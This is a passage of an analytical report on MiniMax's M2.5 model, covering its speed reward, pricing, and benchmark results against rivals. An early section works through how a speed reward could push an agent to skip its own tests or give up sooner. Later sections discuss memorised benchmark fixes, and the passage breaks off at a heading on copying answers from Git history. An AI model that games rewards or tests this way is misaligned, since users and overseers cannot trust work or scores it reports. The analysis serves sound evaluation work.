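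Suppose an agent must read six files before fixing a bug. Each read takes five seconds, and none depends on another. The rest of the work takes 30 seconds, including 20 seconds to run the project's tests. The reference time is 60 seconds. The speed rewards below use an invented formula, 1 minus the ratio of running time to reference time, and are given once at the end.

| Attempt | Time | Ratio to the reference time | Illustrative speed reward |
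|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files one after another | 60 seconds | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reads them all at once | 35 seconds | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reads them all at once and does not run the tests | 15 seconds | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Reading the files together cuts the reading time from 30 seconds to five. Real file reads usually take a fraction of a second, so most of the saving would come from using one model turn instead of six. With slow tools, such as web searches or long test runs, the waiting time matters more.

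### Could the reward encourage skipped checks?

In this example, an agent that skips the tests raises its speed reward by another 0.33. Whether that is worth the risk depends on `β`, the unpublished weight on speed. If a correct repair is rewarded with 1, a wrong one with 0, and `β` is 0.2, the extra speed adds about 0.07 to the total reward. Skipping the tests then raises the average total reward if it lowers the chance of a correct repair by less than about seven percentage points. If `β` were 0.02, the limit would be about 0.7 points.

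The May report includes `β`, but the formula in MiniMax's February article adds the speed reward directly to the performance reward. Speed may still have counted for less than correctness, because `h` could itself produce small numbers.

The performance reward discourages careless work because the grader tests the repair even if the agent didn't. If `β` is small, an agent that breaks something loses far more reward than it gained by hurrying.

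This protection works only if the tests reject wrong repairs. Liu and colleagues found that the tests for many public training tasks accept some, and in those cases the agent can skip its own checks without penalty. A model trained this way might also check less carefully for faults that its graders rarely caught, and a user's project may have no hidden tests to catch those faults.

If every attempt at a very difficult task fails, all the attempts receive the same performance reward, and only the speed and process rewards distinguish them. The model could then learn to give up sooner. MiniMax could prevent this by giving the speed reward only to successful attempts, but its formula shows no such condition.

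A reward for speed should also reduce M2.1's habit of rereading files and running unnecessary tests, but it could remove useful checks too. MiniMax has not published a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the speed reward, which would show whether that copy tests its work more often before submitting it.

### What "37% faster" means

MiniMax's main evidence that M2.5 works faster comes from SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax reported these averages per task:

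| | M2.1 | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 31.3 minutes | 22.8 minutes | 22.9 minutes |
| Tokens | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | Not reported |

MiniMax described the improvement over M2.1 as 37%. That is correct as a measure of speed, because reducing the time per task from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes lets M2.5 finish 37% more tasks in the same time. The time per task fell by 8.5 minutes, or 27%.

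The number of tokens fell by only about 5%. If the running time had fallen by the same proportion, M2.5 would have needed 29.6 minutes per task, so something else saved the other 6.8 minutes. MiniMax credits "improvements in capabilities such as parallel tool calling", but it also says faster text generation helps M2.5 finish complex tasks sooner.

To separate these causes, MiniMax would have to run M2.5 on the same servers with and without parallel calls. It hasn't published such a test. It also hasn't said how many tool calls each model made per turn or how fast its servers ran each model during the comparison.

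The token figures suggest that M2.5 did not make many more calls at once than M2.1 did. Suppose an agent with 50,000 tokens in its context window reads six files. If it makes all six calls together instead of one by one, the model processes those 50,000 tokens once rather than six times, which saves at least 250,000 tokens. One such saving per task would exceed the 200,000-token difference between the two models.

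M2.5 might have made more parallel calls and used the saved tokens for other work, such as extra testing. It might also have run a few very slow calls in parallel, which would save a lot of time but few tokens. Still, faster servers would explain the figures at least as well as widespread use of parallel calls.

MiniMax's tests of web research provide a similar hint. On three benchmarks, including BrowseComp, M2.5 got better results than M2.1 with about 20% fewer rounds. Running several searches in one round would reduce the number of rounds, but so would choosing searches better, which MiniMax emphasised.

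The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, is also hard to interpret because MiniMax did not say whether it timed the standard version of M2.5 or Lightning, which it advertised as generating text twice as fast as other leading models. If it used Lightning, something else must have offset the faster generation, perhaps longer outputs or longer waits for tools.

### The dollar-an-hour claim

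MiniMax called M2.5 the first leading model whose users need not worry about cost. Running it continuously for an hour, the company wrote, costs US$1 at 100 tokens per second and US$0.30 at 50. These were the prices per million tokens:

| | M2.5 | M2.5-Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| New input | US$0.30 | US$0.30 |
| Input read from the cache | US$0.03 | US$0.03 |
| Output | US$1.20 | US$2.40 |

The standard version's output price was half of Lightning's, but its input price was the same. Price Per Token's *MiniMax M2.5 API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed the standard input price as US$0.30 on 14 February, and MiniMax's own price list, *Pay as You Go*, gives the same figure. MiniMax's announcement said the standard version cost half as much as Lightning, which would make its input price US$0.15. M2.5 was also no cheaper than M2.1, whose two versions already had the same prices in January. By October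 2026 MiniMax had renamed Lightning "M2.5-highspeed" on its price list and doubled that version's input price to US$0.60.

The standard version generates 180,000 tokens in an hour, which cost US$0.22. Lightning, at 100 tokens per second, generates 360,000, which cost US$0.86. MiniMax's figure of US$1 an hour for Lightning therefore leaves about US$0.14 for input, enough for roughly 450,000 new tokens. That would suit continuous text generation better than agent work, where most of the tokens are input.

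In the SWE-bench result, the model used 3.52 million tokens in 22.8 minutes. A single copy running at 100 tokens per second could write at most about 137,000 tokens in that time, or 4% of the total. The rest must have been input, and most of that was text the model had already processed on earlier calls.

The cost therefore depends on caching. According to MiniMax's *Prompt Caching*, the service finds repeated text automatically and charges less for it. MiniMax bills the remaining input at the normal price. In the 50-step trajectory described at the start, about 96% of the input was repeated text. The following estimates assume 95%, with the maximum possible output of 137,000 tokens:

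| | Without caching | With 95% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, per task | US$1.34 | US$0.48 |
| Lightning, per hour | US$3.53 | US$1.25 |
| Standard version, per task | US$1.18 | US$0.31 |

The price list also includes US$0.375 per million tokens for writing text to the cache. If MiniMax charged this on all the new input, it would add about six cents to each task.

These estimates are probably somewhat high because the model generates nothing while it waits for a tool. If it generated 60,000 tokens per task instead of 137,000, Lightning would cost US$0.29 per task with caching, or about US$0.78 per hour. MiniMax's figure of a dollar an hour is therefore realistic for a coding agent, but only if the server can reuse most of the input. A harness that keeps rewriting the start of the conversation would lose much of the caching discount.

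MiniMax also wrote that US$10,000 would keep four copies of M2.5 running for a year. That is 35,040 hours in total, which would cost US$10,512 at US$0.30 per hour. The claim therefore applies to the standard version, since Lightning would cost about US$35,000 at US$1 per hour.

MiniMax's claim that M2.5 cost 10% as much per SWE-bench task as Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to check. The company didn't give either model's cost in dollars, say whether it counted cache discounts, or report how many tokens Opus used.

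### Speed and cost in outside measurements

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax* listed M2.5 at 83 tokens per second on MiniMax's own service, and in September Artificial Analysis measured 91. Both figures exclude the wait before the first text arrives. The price listed with them matches the standard version, so that version was running well above its advertised 50 tokens per second. Price Per Token had already reported 80 tokens per second two days after the announcement.

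A customer who paid twice as much for Lightning's output may therefore have gained little speed if Lightning ran at its advertised 100 tokens per second. None of these measurements covered Lightning separately.

M2.1 was slightly faster than M2.5 in both months, at 96 and 97 tokens per second. If this was also true in February, faster text generation could not explain M2.5's shorter running time on SWE-bench. But server speeds can change a lot in six months, and MiniMax ran that benchmark on internal systems.

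By November, the speed that Artificial Analysis listed for M2.5 had fallen to 54 tokens per second. The model may not have become slower, because the firm's comparison of companies hosting M2.5 now divided the output by the total time for a request, including the initial wait, which lowers the result. In that comparison, the time before the model began its answer ranged from about 20 seconds on DigitalOcean to 63 seconds on DeepInfra.

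In the August measurements, M2.5 took 31.7 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer and spent 24 of those seconds reasoning. An agent may reason much less before a simple tool call, but combining several calls in one turn can still save time by avoiding repeated reasoning, even when the tools are fast.

Outside testing also supports MiniMax's finding that M2.5 used only slightly fewer tokens than M2.1. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, M2.5 used about 56 million output tokens and M2.1 used 58 million, which Artificial Analysis described as no material change. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 used about 167 million.

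M2.5 was still inexpensive in November 2026, when the median price among the companies offering it was the same as MiniMax's own price. Comparable open-weight models had median prices of US$0.53 per million input tokens and US$2.10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis calculated an average price for M2.5 of US$0.21 per million tokens, based on a mixture of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. A coding agent repeats more of its input than that, so the standard version costs only about US$0.09 per million tokens with caching in the SWE-bench estimate above.

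These prices seem high enough for MiniMax to make a profit on each token. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* estimates what it would cost a large cloud company to serve the models on its own hardware. At 43 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost US$0.06 on NVIDIA's GB300 system and US$0.09 on AMD's MI355X. At 62 tokens per second, the costs rise to US$0.09 and US$0.13. Faster service costs more because fewer users can share the same processors, which helps explain why MiniMax charged extra for Lightning. MiniMax's own costs may be higher, particularly if it uses rented or older hardware.

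## The coding and agent scores MiniMax reported

MiniMax argued that M2.5 works about as well as its more expensive rivals, citing a launch chart of eight benchmarks. The chart, reproduced by The Decoder, compared M2.5 with M2.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Five of the tests were public, and MiniMax had built or adapted the other three.

In May, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gave M2.5's scores on 23 benchmarks, including several on which it did badly. By then M2.5 was the baseline for its successor, M2.7, so MiniMax had less reason to choose tests on which M2.5 did well. The company may instead have preferred those on which M2.7 had improved most.

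### SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses

M2.5's headline result was 80.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 points above M2.1, or about 31 more tasks solved. MiniMax ran the benchmark four times in Claude Code and averaged the results. Its earlier page for M2.1 had listed 80.9 for Opus 4.5, 80.0 for GPT-5.2 and 78.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. According to mlabonne, Opus 4.6 scored within a percentage point of M2.5. The leading models were therefore only a few points apart, and their tests did not all use the same harness or number of runs. For example, iWeaver's *MiniMax M2.5 Highlights* notes that Anthropic averaged 25 trials for Opus 4.6 and obtained 81.42 after adjusting the prompt.

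MiniMax also replaced Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task, but did not say what it used instead. A developer who connects M2.5 to Claude Code would normally get the default prompt, so their results might differ from MiniMax's.

MiniMax also compared M2.5 with Opus 4.6 in two other harnesses, keeping the default prompts. M2.5 scored 79.7 to Opus 4.6's 78.9 in Droid, and 76.1 to 75.9 in OpenCode. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so M2.5 led by four tasks in Droid and one in OpenCode.

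Leads this small can easily arise by chance, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling settings. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The strongest model they tested, Devstral 2, averaged 63.5% in one harness, but single runs ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%.

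The standard deviation of those runs, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 1.1 points. If M2.5's and Opus 4.6's scores varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Averaging four runs of each would halve that to 0.8, which equals M2.5's lead in Droid. MiniMax does not clearly say whether it averaged several runs in Droid and OpenCode.

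The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Suppose the four-task lead came from 40 of the 500 tasks, with M2.5 solving 22 that Opus 4.6 failed and Opus 4.6 solving 18 that M2.5 failed. Forty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 64% of the time. The results support MiniMax's point that M2.5 repaired these bugs about as well as Opus 4.6, but they don't show that it was better.

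Changing the harness affected scores more than changing the model did. Moving from Droid to OpenCode lowered M2.5's score by 3.6 points and Opus 4.6's by 3.0. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in customer-service tasks, where one of four harnesses gave the worst score for all three models tested. Changing the harness moved a model's result by up to four tasks out of 15, but with so few tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant for any single model. M2.5 and Opus 4.6 were again almost level in the SWE-bench team's harness, which Willison notes uses the same system prompt for every model.

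MiniMax presented the Droid and OpenCode results as evidence that M2.5 could work in harnesses unlike those used in training. The OpenCode result is weak evidence, because MiniMax's article on Forge describes training a coding agent based on OpenCode. That agent may have differed from the public version of OpenCode, but the harness was not entirely new to the model.

The improvement over earlier MiniMax models is much clearer. In Droid, M2.5 scored 8.4 points higher than M2.1, which scored 71.3. MiniMax had overridden the default prompt for M2.1, so the conditions differed, but the prompt change is unlikely to account for all of the gain. MiniMax wrote that its models were improving faster on this benchmark than the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, but MiniMax's models had started from a lower score and had more of the easier tasks left to solve.

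### Other coding benchmarks

In January, MiniMax listed the main limits of SWE-bench: it covers only Python, tests only bug fixes, and usually measures a model in one harness. The company's other coding scores give a broader view of the model's ability. The table uses the figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*.

| Benchmark | Task | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs in industrial-grade code projects | 55.4 | 57.3 |
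| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairs in several programming languages | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | A separate collection of repairs in several languages | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| VIBE-Pro | Building complete applications | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line and system work | 51.7 | 65.4 |

For the three repair benchmarks, MiniMax ran both models in Claude Code and averaged four trials. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so this choice of harness probably did not disadvantage Opus 4.6. In the launch comparison, M2.5 led Multi-SWE-bench by one point, but Opus 4.6 was 3.7 points ahead on the other multilingual test. These two results give little reason to call M2.5 the better model for languages other than Python.

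M2.5 improved only slightly on M2.1 in multilingual coding, by 1.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1.9 on Multi-SWE-bench, though MiniMax's announcement described its performance there as "especially pronounced". The gain on the Python tasks in the same harness was more than three times as large. MiniMax had concentrated on languages other than Python for M2.1, which may have left less room for quick improvement in them.

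VIBE-Pro is MiniMax's own benchmark. MiniMax averaged three runs and reported that M2.5 was on a par with Opus 4.5. The benchmark's automatic verifier, which runs in Claude Code, works much like the Agent-as-a-Verifier that graded M2.5's training tasks, and this similarity may have raised M2.5's score. If the training verifier regularly missed a certain fault, training would not have taught M2.5 to avoid it, and the benchmark's verifier might miss it too. As far as is publicly known, Opus 4.6 was not trained with MiniMax's graders, and it still scored slightly higher.

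On Terminal-Bench, M2.5 was almost 14 points behind. MiniMax allowed two hours per task, gave each container eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, repaired some faulty environments, and repeated attempts that ended with an empty answer. In February it said it had used Claude Code. In the May report it names Terminus-2 as the harness instead but gives M2.5 exactly the same score, so it probably reused the earlier result. It also took some competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports. Part of the gap may therefore come from the test conditions, but the gap is much larger than the differences in bug-repair scores.

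### Web research with a fresh start

On BrowseComp, the search for obscure facts, M2.5 scored 76.3, compared with 62.0 for M2.1. Both figures depend on context management.

MiniMax's harness clears the history at the 30% limit, which is about 58,000 tokens for M2.5. Suppose an agent is looking for a scientist who studied in one country, won a certain prize and later ran a museum, and it spends 58,000 tokens researching the wrong person. The harness then removes those searches, and the agent starts again from the question.

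This can help because the agent no longer has evidence for a bad guess in its context, and because it gets several fresh attempts at a hard question. But the agent may repeat searches it has already made, and notes in its earlier replies can't prevent this because the harness deletes them too.

MiniMax did not publish M2.5's score without the rule. Its earlier results for other models, which NVIDIA reproduces on its page for M2.1, show how much context management can add:

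| Model | BrowseComp without context management | With context management | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 67.6 | 16.2 |
| M2.1 | 47.4 | 62.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8 | 59.2 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 6.5 |

The rule helped some models much more than others. It cut GPT-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 from 14.4 points to 2.4. Anyone comparing M2.5's 76.3 with a score from another source therefore needs to know how the other test handled long histories.

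The Decoder reported that M2.5 beat Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at web search. That is true of the models in this table, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a higher score of 84.0 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also led on Wide Search, which tests long research across many sources, by 79.4 to 70.3. MiniMax's announcement had called M2.5's performance on both benchmarks "industry-leading".

MiniMax built a third test, RISE, because it considered search to be only a small part of professional research. The questions come from human experts, and the agent has to run searches and operate complex web pages through a browser. MiniMax said in the announcement that M2.5 "excels" at such work, but gave no score in the text. In the May report, M2.5 scored 50.2, compared with 68.5 for Opus 4.6 and 58.8 for Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

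M2.5 improved on M2.1 in all three tests while using about 20% fewer rounds on average. MiniMax gave only this average, so it is unclear whether the reduction was as large on RISE, where each round may involve several browser actions, as on the simpler searches.

### Two tests of tool use

M2.5's largest lead was in multi-turn function calling, in which a model chooses tools and fills in their settings over a conversation. It scored 76.8 on this part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). According to the blogger mlabonne, that was more than 13 points above Opus 4.6 and 39.4 above M2.1. mlabonne also called it "cheeky" to report only the multi-turn part of the benchmark. MiniMax left BFCL out of the May report.

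M2.5 did less well on Toolathlon, which requires many different kinds of tools, scoring 38.3 against 47.2 for Opus 4.6. M2.1 had scored 43.5 in December, so M2.5 appears to be worse than its predecessor on this test. The May report says that scores rose from M2 to M2.5 to M2.7 on 11 benchmarks, including Toolathlon, but it leaves M2.1 out of that comparison. The May figures imply a score of 18.8 for the original M2, up from 16.7 in December, so MiniMax may have changed the test between the two reports. A change of about two points would not explain a fall of about five, although a change to the test might have affected the models differently.

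### Office work

For office tasks, MiniMax adapted OpenAI's GDPval assignments into a benchmark called GDPval-MM. Two agents attempt the same assignment, and a language model compares their finished files and complete trajectories, then scores the result as a win, tie or loss. M2.5's average win rate against other mainstream models was 59.0%. *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI* (Shah, 2026) gives 24.6% for M2.1 and 73.5% for Opus 4.6.

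The 59% win rate is an average across opponents, so M2.5 could have lost to the best models more often than it beat them. A model that won 90% of its comparisons with a weak rival and 28% with a strong one would also average 59%. MiniMax did not list the results against each opponent, name the judge or explain how it counted ties. The judge also saw each agent's steps, so it could have preferred a certain style of working.

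The order of the three models is still plausible. In the May report, M2.5 scored 35.0 and Opus 4.6 scored 55.0 on GDPval-AA, a version of the test judged by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis also rated M2.5 above M2.1 in February. M2.5 was much better than M2.1 at office work but remained well behind Opus 4.6.

MiniMax's spreadsheet benchmark, MEWC, contains 179 problems from the Microsoft Excel World Championship, an esports competition. A program compares the agent's answers with the correct values cell by cell, much as MiniMax graded spreadsheets in training. M2.5 scored 74.4. The benchmark tests Excel puzzles, and MiniMax had a separate test for financial models. VentureBeat nevertheless took the score as evidence of skill in financial modelling and suggested that M2.5 could handle specialised work in law and finance with little oversight.

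The May report replaced MEWC with a harder selection of 100 problems, on which M2.5 scored 49.8, Opus 4.6 scored 62.0 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.2. Oddly, Anthropic's cheaper model did much better than its flagship. Small differences in how a model used the spreadsheet tools may have greatly affected the score.

### Where the gaps were much wider

M2.5 was far behind on several longer or more open-ended tasks. All of these scores come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, and only MLE Bench Lite is a public benchmark.

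| Benchmark | Task | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | Write a whole code project from a description | 26.6 | 43.7 | 35.9 |
| HyperTask | Build an application with about 100 requirements | 59.4 | 75.7 | 50.9 |
| MLE Bench Lite | Compete in machine-learning contests | 51.5 | 75.7 | 66.6 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | Build financial models in Excel | 33.8 | 69.0 | 35.6 |

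In MLE Bench Lite, an agent enters 22 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each. The score is the share of attempts that earn a medal, averaged over three trials. M2.5's score corresponds to 34 medals in 66 attempts, and Opus 4.6's to 50.

These tasks give the agent much less to start from than bug fixing does. A SWE-bench task comes with an existing project, a specific bug and older tests that the agent can run. In NL2Repo, the agent has only a description and must decide how to divide the program into files and how the parts should communicate. A poor decision at the start can spoil code it writes hours later. In a machine-learning contest, the agent also has to judge when to abandon an approach that has stopped improving.

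Small differences in reliability matter more over a long task. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish 20 dependent steps without an error about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%. An agent can often notice and correct its mistakes, so real results do not follow this calculation exactly.

The two tests of building applications fit this explanation. M2.5 scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6 on VIBE-Pro but 16.3 points below it on HyperTask, which MiniMax designed for long projects. Project length may not be the only cause, because VIBE-Pro is graded by an automatic verifier and HyperTask is graded against criteria written by experts.

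Training data probably mattered too. The pull requests behind many of M2.5's training tasks mostly change existing projects, and MiniMax didn't add more data about complete projects until M2.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also suggest that general ability was not enough. The model beat Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but got barely half of Opus's score in financial modelling and did worse than M2.5 on HyperTask.

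Financial modelling is also harder to check than code. If an agent leaves out a loan repayment due in the third year, every formula may calculate without an error, but the forecast will still be wrong. Experts wrote the criteria for judging the financial models. MiniMax had trained M2.5 using experts' requirements for office work, but an AI model cannot learn which assumptions to make from a program that compares cells, like the one MiniMax used for many spreadsheet tasks.

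These gaps are hard for others to reproduce because MiniMax used its own benchmarks. But the company had little reason to exaggerate how far it trailed Anthropic, and the gap on the public MLE Bench Lite is similar in size.

### Reasoning and knowledge

MiniMax also tested M2.5 on questions that required no tools, following the methods of Artificial Analysis:

| Test | M2.1 | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
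|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 86.3 | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.0 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.0 | 44.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 75.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many subjects) | 22.2 | 19.4 | 30.7 | 31.4 |

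The largest gain was in reasoning over long documents, which helps agents whose context windows fill with files and search results. M2.5 also followed precise instructions much better than Opus 4.6. It trailed both American models in mathematics and science.

The fall on Humanity's Last Exam may reflect a loss of factual knowledge. The score on MMLU-Pro, another broad test of knowledge, also fell, from 88.0 for M2.1 to 85.2 for M2.5 in the May report, or 80.1 on M2.5's Hugging Face page. MiniMax had mixed general questions into reinforcement learning to prevent this kind of loss, but the approach may not have worked completely. An agent with web access can look up many missing facts, but only if it detects that it lacks them.

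### What M2.5 did inside MiniMax

MiniMax said M2.5 completes 30% of the company's tasks and generates 80% of its new code. These figures are harder to interpret than the benchmark scores. VentureBeat repeated both without defining either. Shah attributed the 30% to MiniMax Agent, which the company had launched the month before. If that is right, earlier models may have completed some of the tasks.

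The first figure depends on what counts as a task. Suppose M2.5 handles 30 requests that would each take an employee two minutes, and employees do 70 jobs that take an hour each. The model has completed 30% of the tasks but saved one hour of work out of 71, or 1.4%. If the 30 tasks were long research projects, the same percentage would represent a lot of work. MiniMax did not report the hours saved or how often employees had to redo the work.

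The 80% figure has a similar problem, because MiniMax did not say whether it counted lines, files or commits. Coding agents can quickly produce long test files and routine code, which would raise a count of lines, while a programmer might spend a week finding the cause of a fault and change only three lines to fix it.

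## Tests of M2.5 by others

Within a week of the release, the SWE-bench team tested M2.5 and its main rivals with its simple "bash only" harness. M2.5 solved 379 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 75.8%. MiniMax had reported 80.2%. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the companies that made the models.

Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. Gemini 3 Flash tied with M2.5, and Opus 4.6 followed with 75.6%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 72.8%. Willison points out that the run left out GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time.

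M2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by one task. In its chart, the team labeled M2.5's result "high reasoning" but not Opus 4.6's, so the two models may not have been allowed the same amount of reasoning before acting.

The harness probably explains most of the 4.4-point gap between this result and MiniMax's. MiniMax used Claude Code with its own system prompt, while the SWE-bench team gave every model the same prompt and only a command line. M2.1's scores varied by the same amount across harnesses. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists M2.1 at 74.8 in SWE-agent, 71.0 in OpenHands and 70.4 in mini-SWE-agent, the SWE-bench team's harness.

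The lower score therefore doesn't show that MiniMax's figure was wrong. Nobody outside the company can repeat its test exactly, because MiniMax has not published the prompt it used. The model's Hugging Face page now lists 75.8 as an outside result, alongside MiniMax's own 80.2.

### A second run of the same benchmark

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, also used mini-SWE-agent. Its SWE-bench Verified results put M2.5 slightly below M2.1:

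| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | US$1.22 | 5 min 51 s |
| M2.1 | 74.8% | US$0.44 | 6 min 26 s |
| M2.5 | 74.2% | US$0.46 | 6 min 43 s |

MiniMax had measured a gain of about 31 tasks over M2.1 and a 27% cut in running time. In Vals AI's test, M2.5 solved three fewer tasks than M2.1 and took 17 seconds longer per task. The further training may have helped M2.5 mainly in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code and Droid. A harness with only one tool may also allow fewer parallel calls.

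Opus 4.6 solved 20 more tasks than M2.5. Its lead was three points on tasks that should take an engineer less than 15 minutes, four on those that take up to an hour, and five on those that take one to four hours.

Test conditions can differ even when the harness is the same. M2.1 scored 67.0 in mini-SWE-agent when MiniMax ran it, 70.4 in Wizwand's list and 74.8 at Vals AI. Testers may use different harness versions, output limits and reasoning settings, so it is safer to compare scores from one tester than scores from different testers.

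### The case against SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

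- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%):** These demand details that the bug report never mentions. One task asks for a change to the Python tool pylint, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A correct repair that gives the function another name fails.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%):** These check for extra work. One SymPy task describes a single fault in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the original pull request repaired three, and the tests cover them all.
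- **Other faults (5.1%).**

OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact wording from some of the tasks. Given part of a sentence from a Django bug report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including the exact condition the programmers had added.

Leaked knowledge can also help a model pass a faulty test. The test for another Django task requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django.

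OpenAI stood to gain from dropping a benchmark on which Anthropic's model led, but much of its evidence also counts against its own model. Its judgement that the 82 faulty tasks were nearly impossible now looks doubtful. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, but by September 2026 Vals AI had recorded 97% for Claude Opus 5, which must therefore have solved at least 67 of the 82. Either many of these tasks were easier than OpenAI believed, or newer models know or guess what the tests require.

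OpenAI did not test M2.5 in its study, so the study gives no direct evidence that M2.5 had memorised repairs. But it weakens any conclusion drawn from a lead of one task, or even four, because dozens of the benchmark's tests are disputed.

Vals AI kept using the benchmark until the scores were too high to separate the best models, then archived it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder leaks. M2.5 scored about two points below Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, according to MiniMax's own figures.

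### Problems too new to have leaked

To avoid leaks, SWE-rebench (2026) collects recent problems from GitHub and runs each model on them five times. Its February set has 57 problems from 46 projects. M2.5 came out that same month, so it can hardly have learned the repairs in training. For some tasks, SWE-rebench also gives the model the names of the functions that the tests will call, which deals with faults like the one in the pylint task.

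The table compares its results with the two runs of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench team | Vals AI | SWE-rebench, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 58.5 |
| M2.5 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 54.6 |
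| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8 | 75.0 | 52.5 |

M2.5 beat GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in both runs of the old benchmark, but lost to all four on the new problems. Gemini 3 Flash's ranking fell in the same way. Memorised repairs could produce this pattern, as could training focused on tasks like those in SWE-bench. But GPT-5.2 had also memorised some repairs and still did well on the new problems, so memorisation alone cannot explain the ranking.

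On a set of 57 problems, M2.5's 10.7-point gap to Opus 4.6 is about six problems per run. Scores varied too little between repeated runs to explain the gap, but it might be larger or smaller with another month's problems.

Part of the gap arose because M2.5 was less consistent across attempts. It solved 36 of the problems at least once in five attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved 40. On an average attempt, M2.5 solved about 31 and Opus 4.6 about 37. The gap on an average attempt would matter more to a developer who asks for a single repair.

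MiniMax claimed that M2.5 costs 10% as much as Opus 4.6, and SWE-rebench's results support this much better than Vals AI's do. In SWE-rebench's runs, M2.5 used 79% more tokens than Opus 4.6 but cost US$0.13 per problem compared with US$1.12, or about 12% as much. In Vals AI's tests it cost 38% as much. The difference is probably due to caching. In SWE-rebench's runs, 90% of M2.5's tokens came from the cache, while Vals AI apparently received no cache discount, since its cost for M2.1 works out at about US$0.31 per million tokens, close to MiniMax's full input price.

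These tests only partly support MiniMax's claim that M2.5 matches Anthropic's flagship, Opus 4.6. M2.5 came close to Opus on a familiar set of Python bugs, at a fraction of the price, but Opus was clearly ahead on unfamiliar ones. M2.5 is better described as competitive with the best open-source models, as SWE-rebench remarked in January's results, than as equal to Opus.

### Copying answers from the Git history

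OpenHands, which develops an open-source harness, tested M2.5 with early access from MiniMax and published its results on 12 February. M2.5 came fourth on the OpenHands Index, behind two Claude Opus models and GPT-5.2 Codex, and was the first open-weight model to beat Claude Sonnet. MiniMax was also paying for a period of free use on OpenHands' service.

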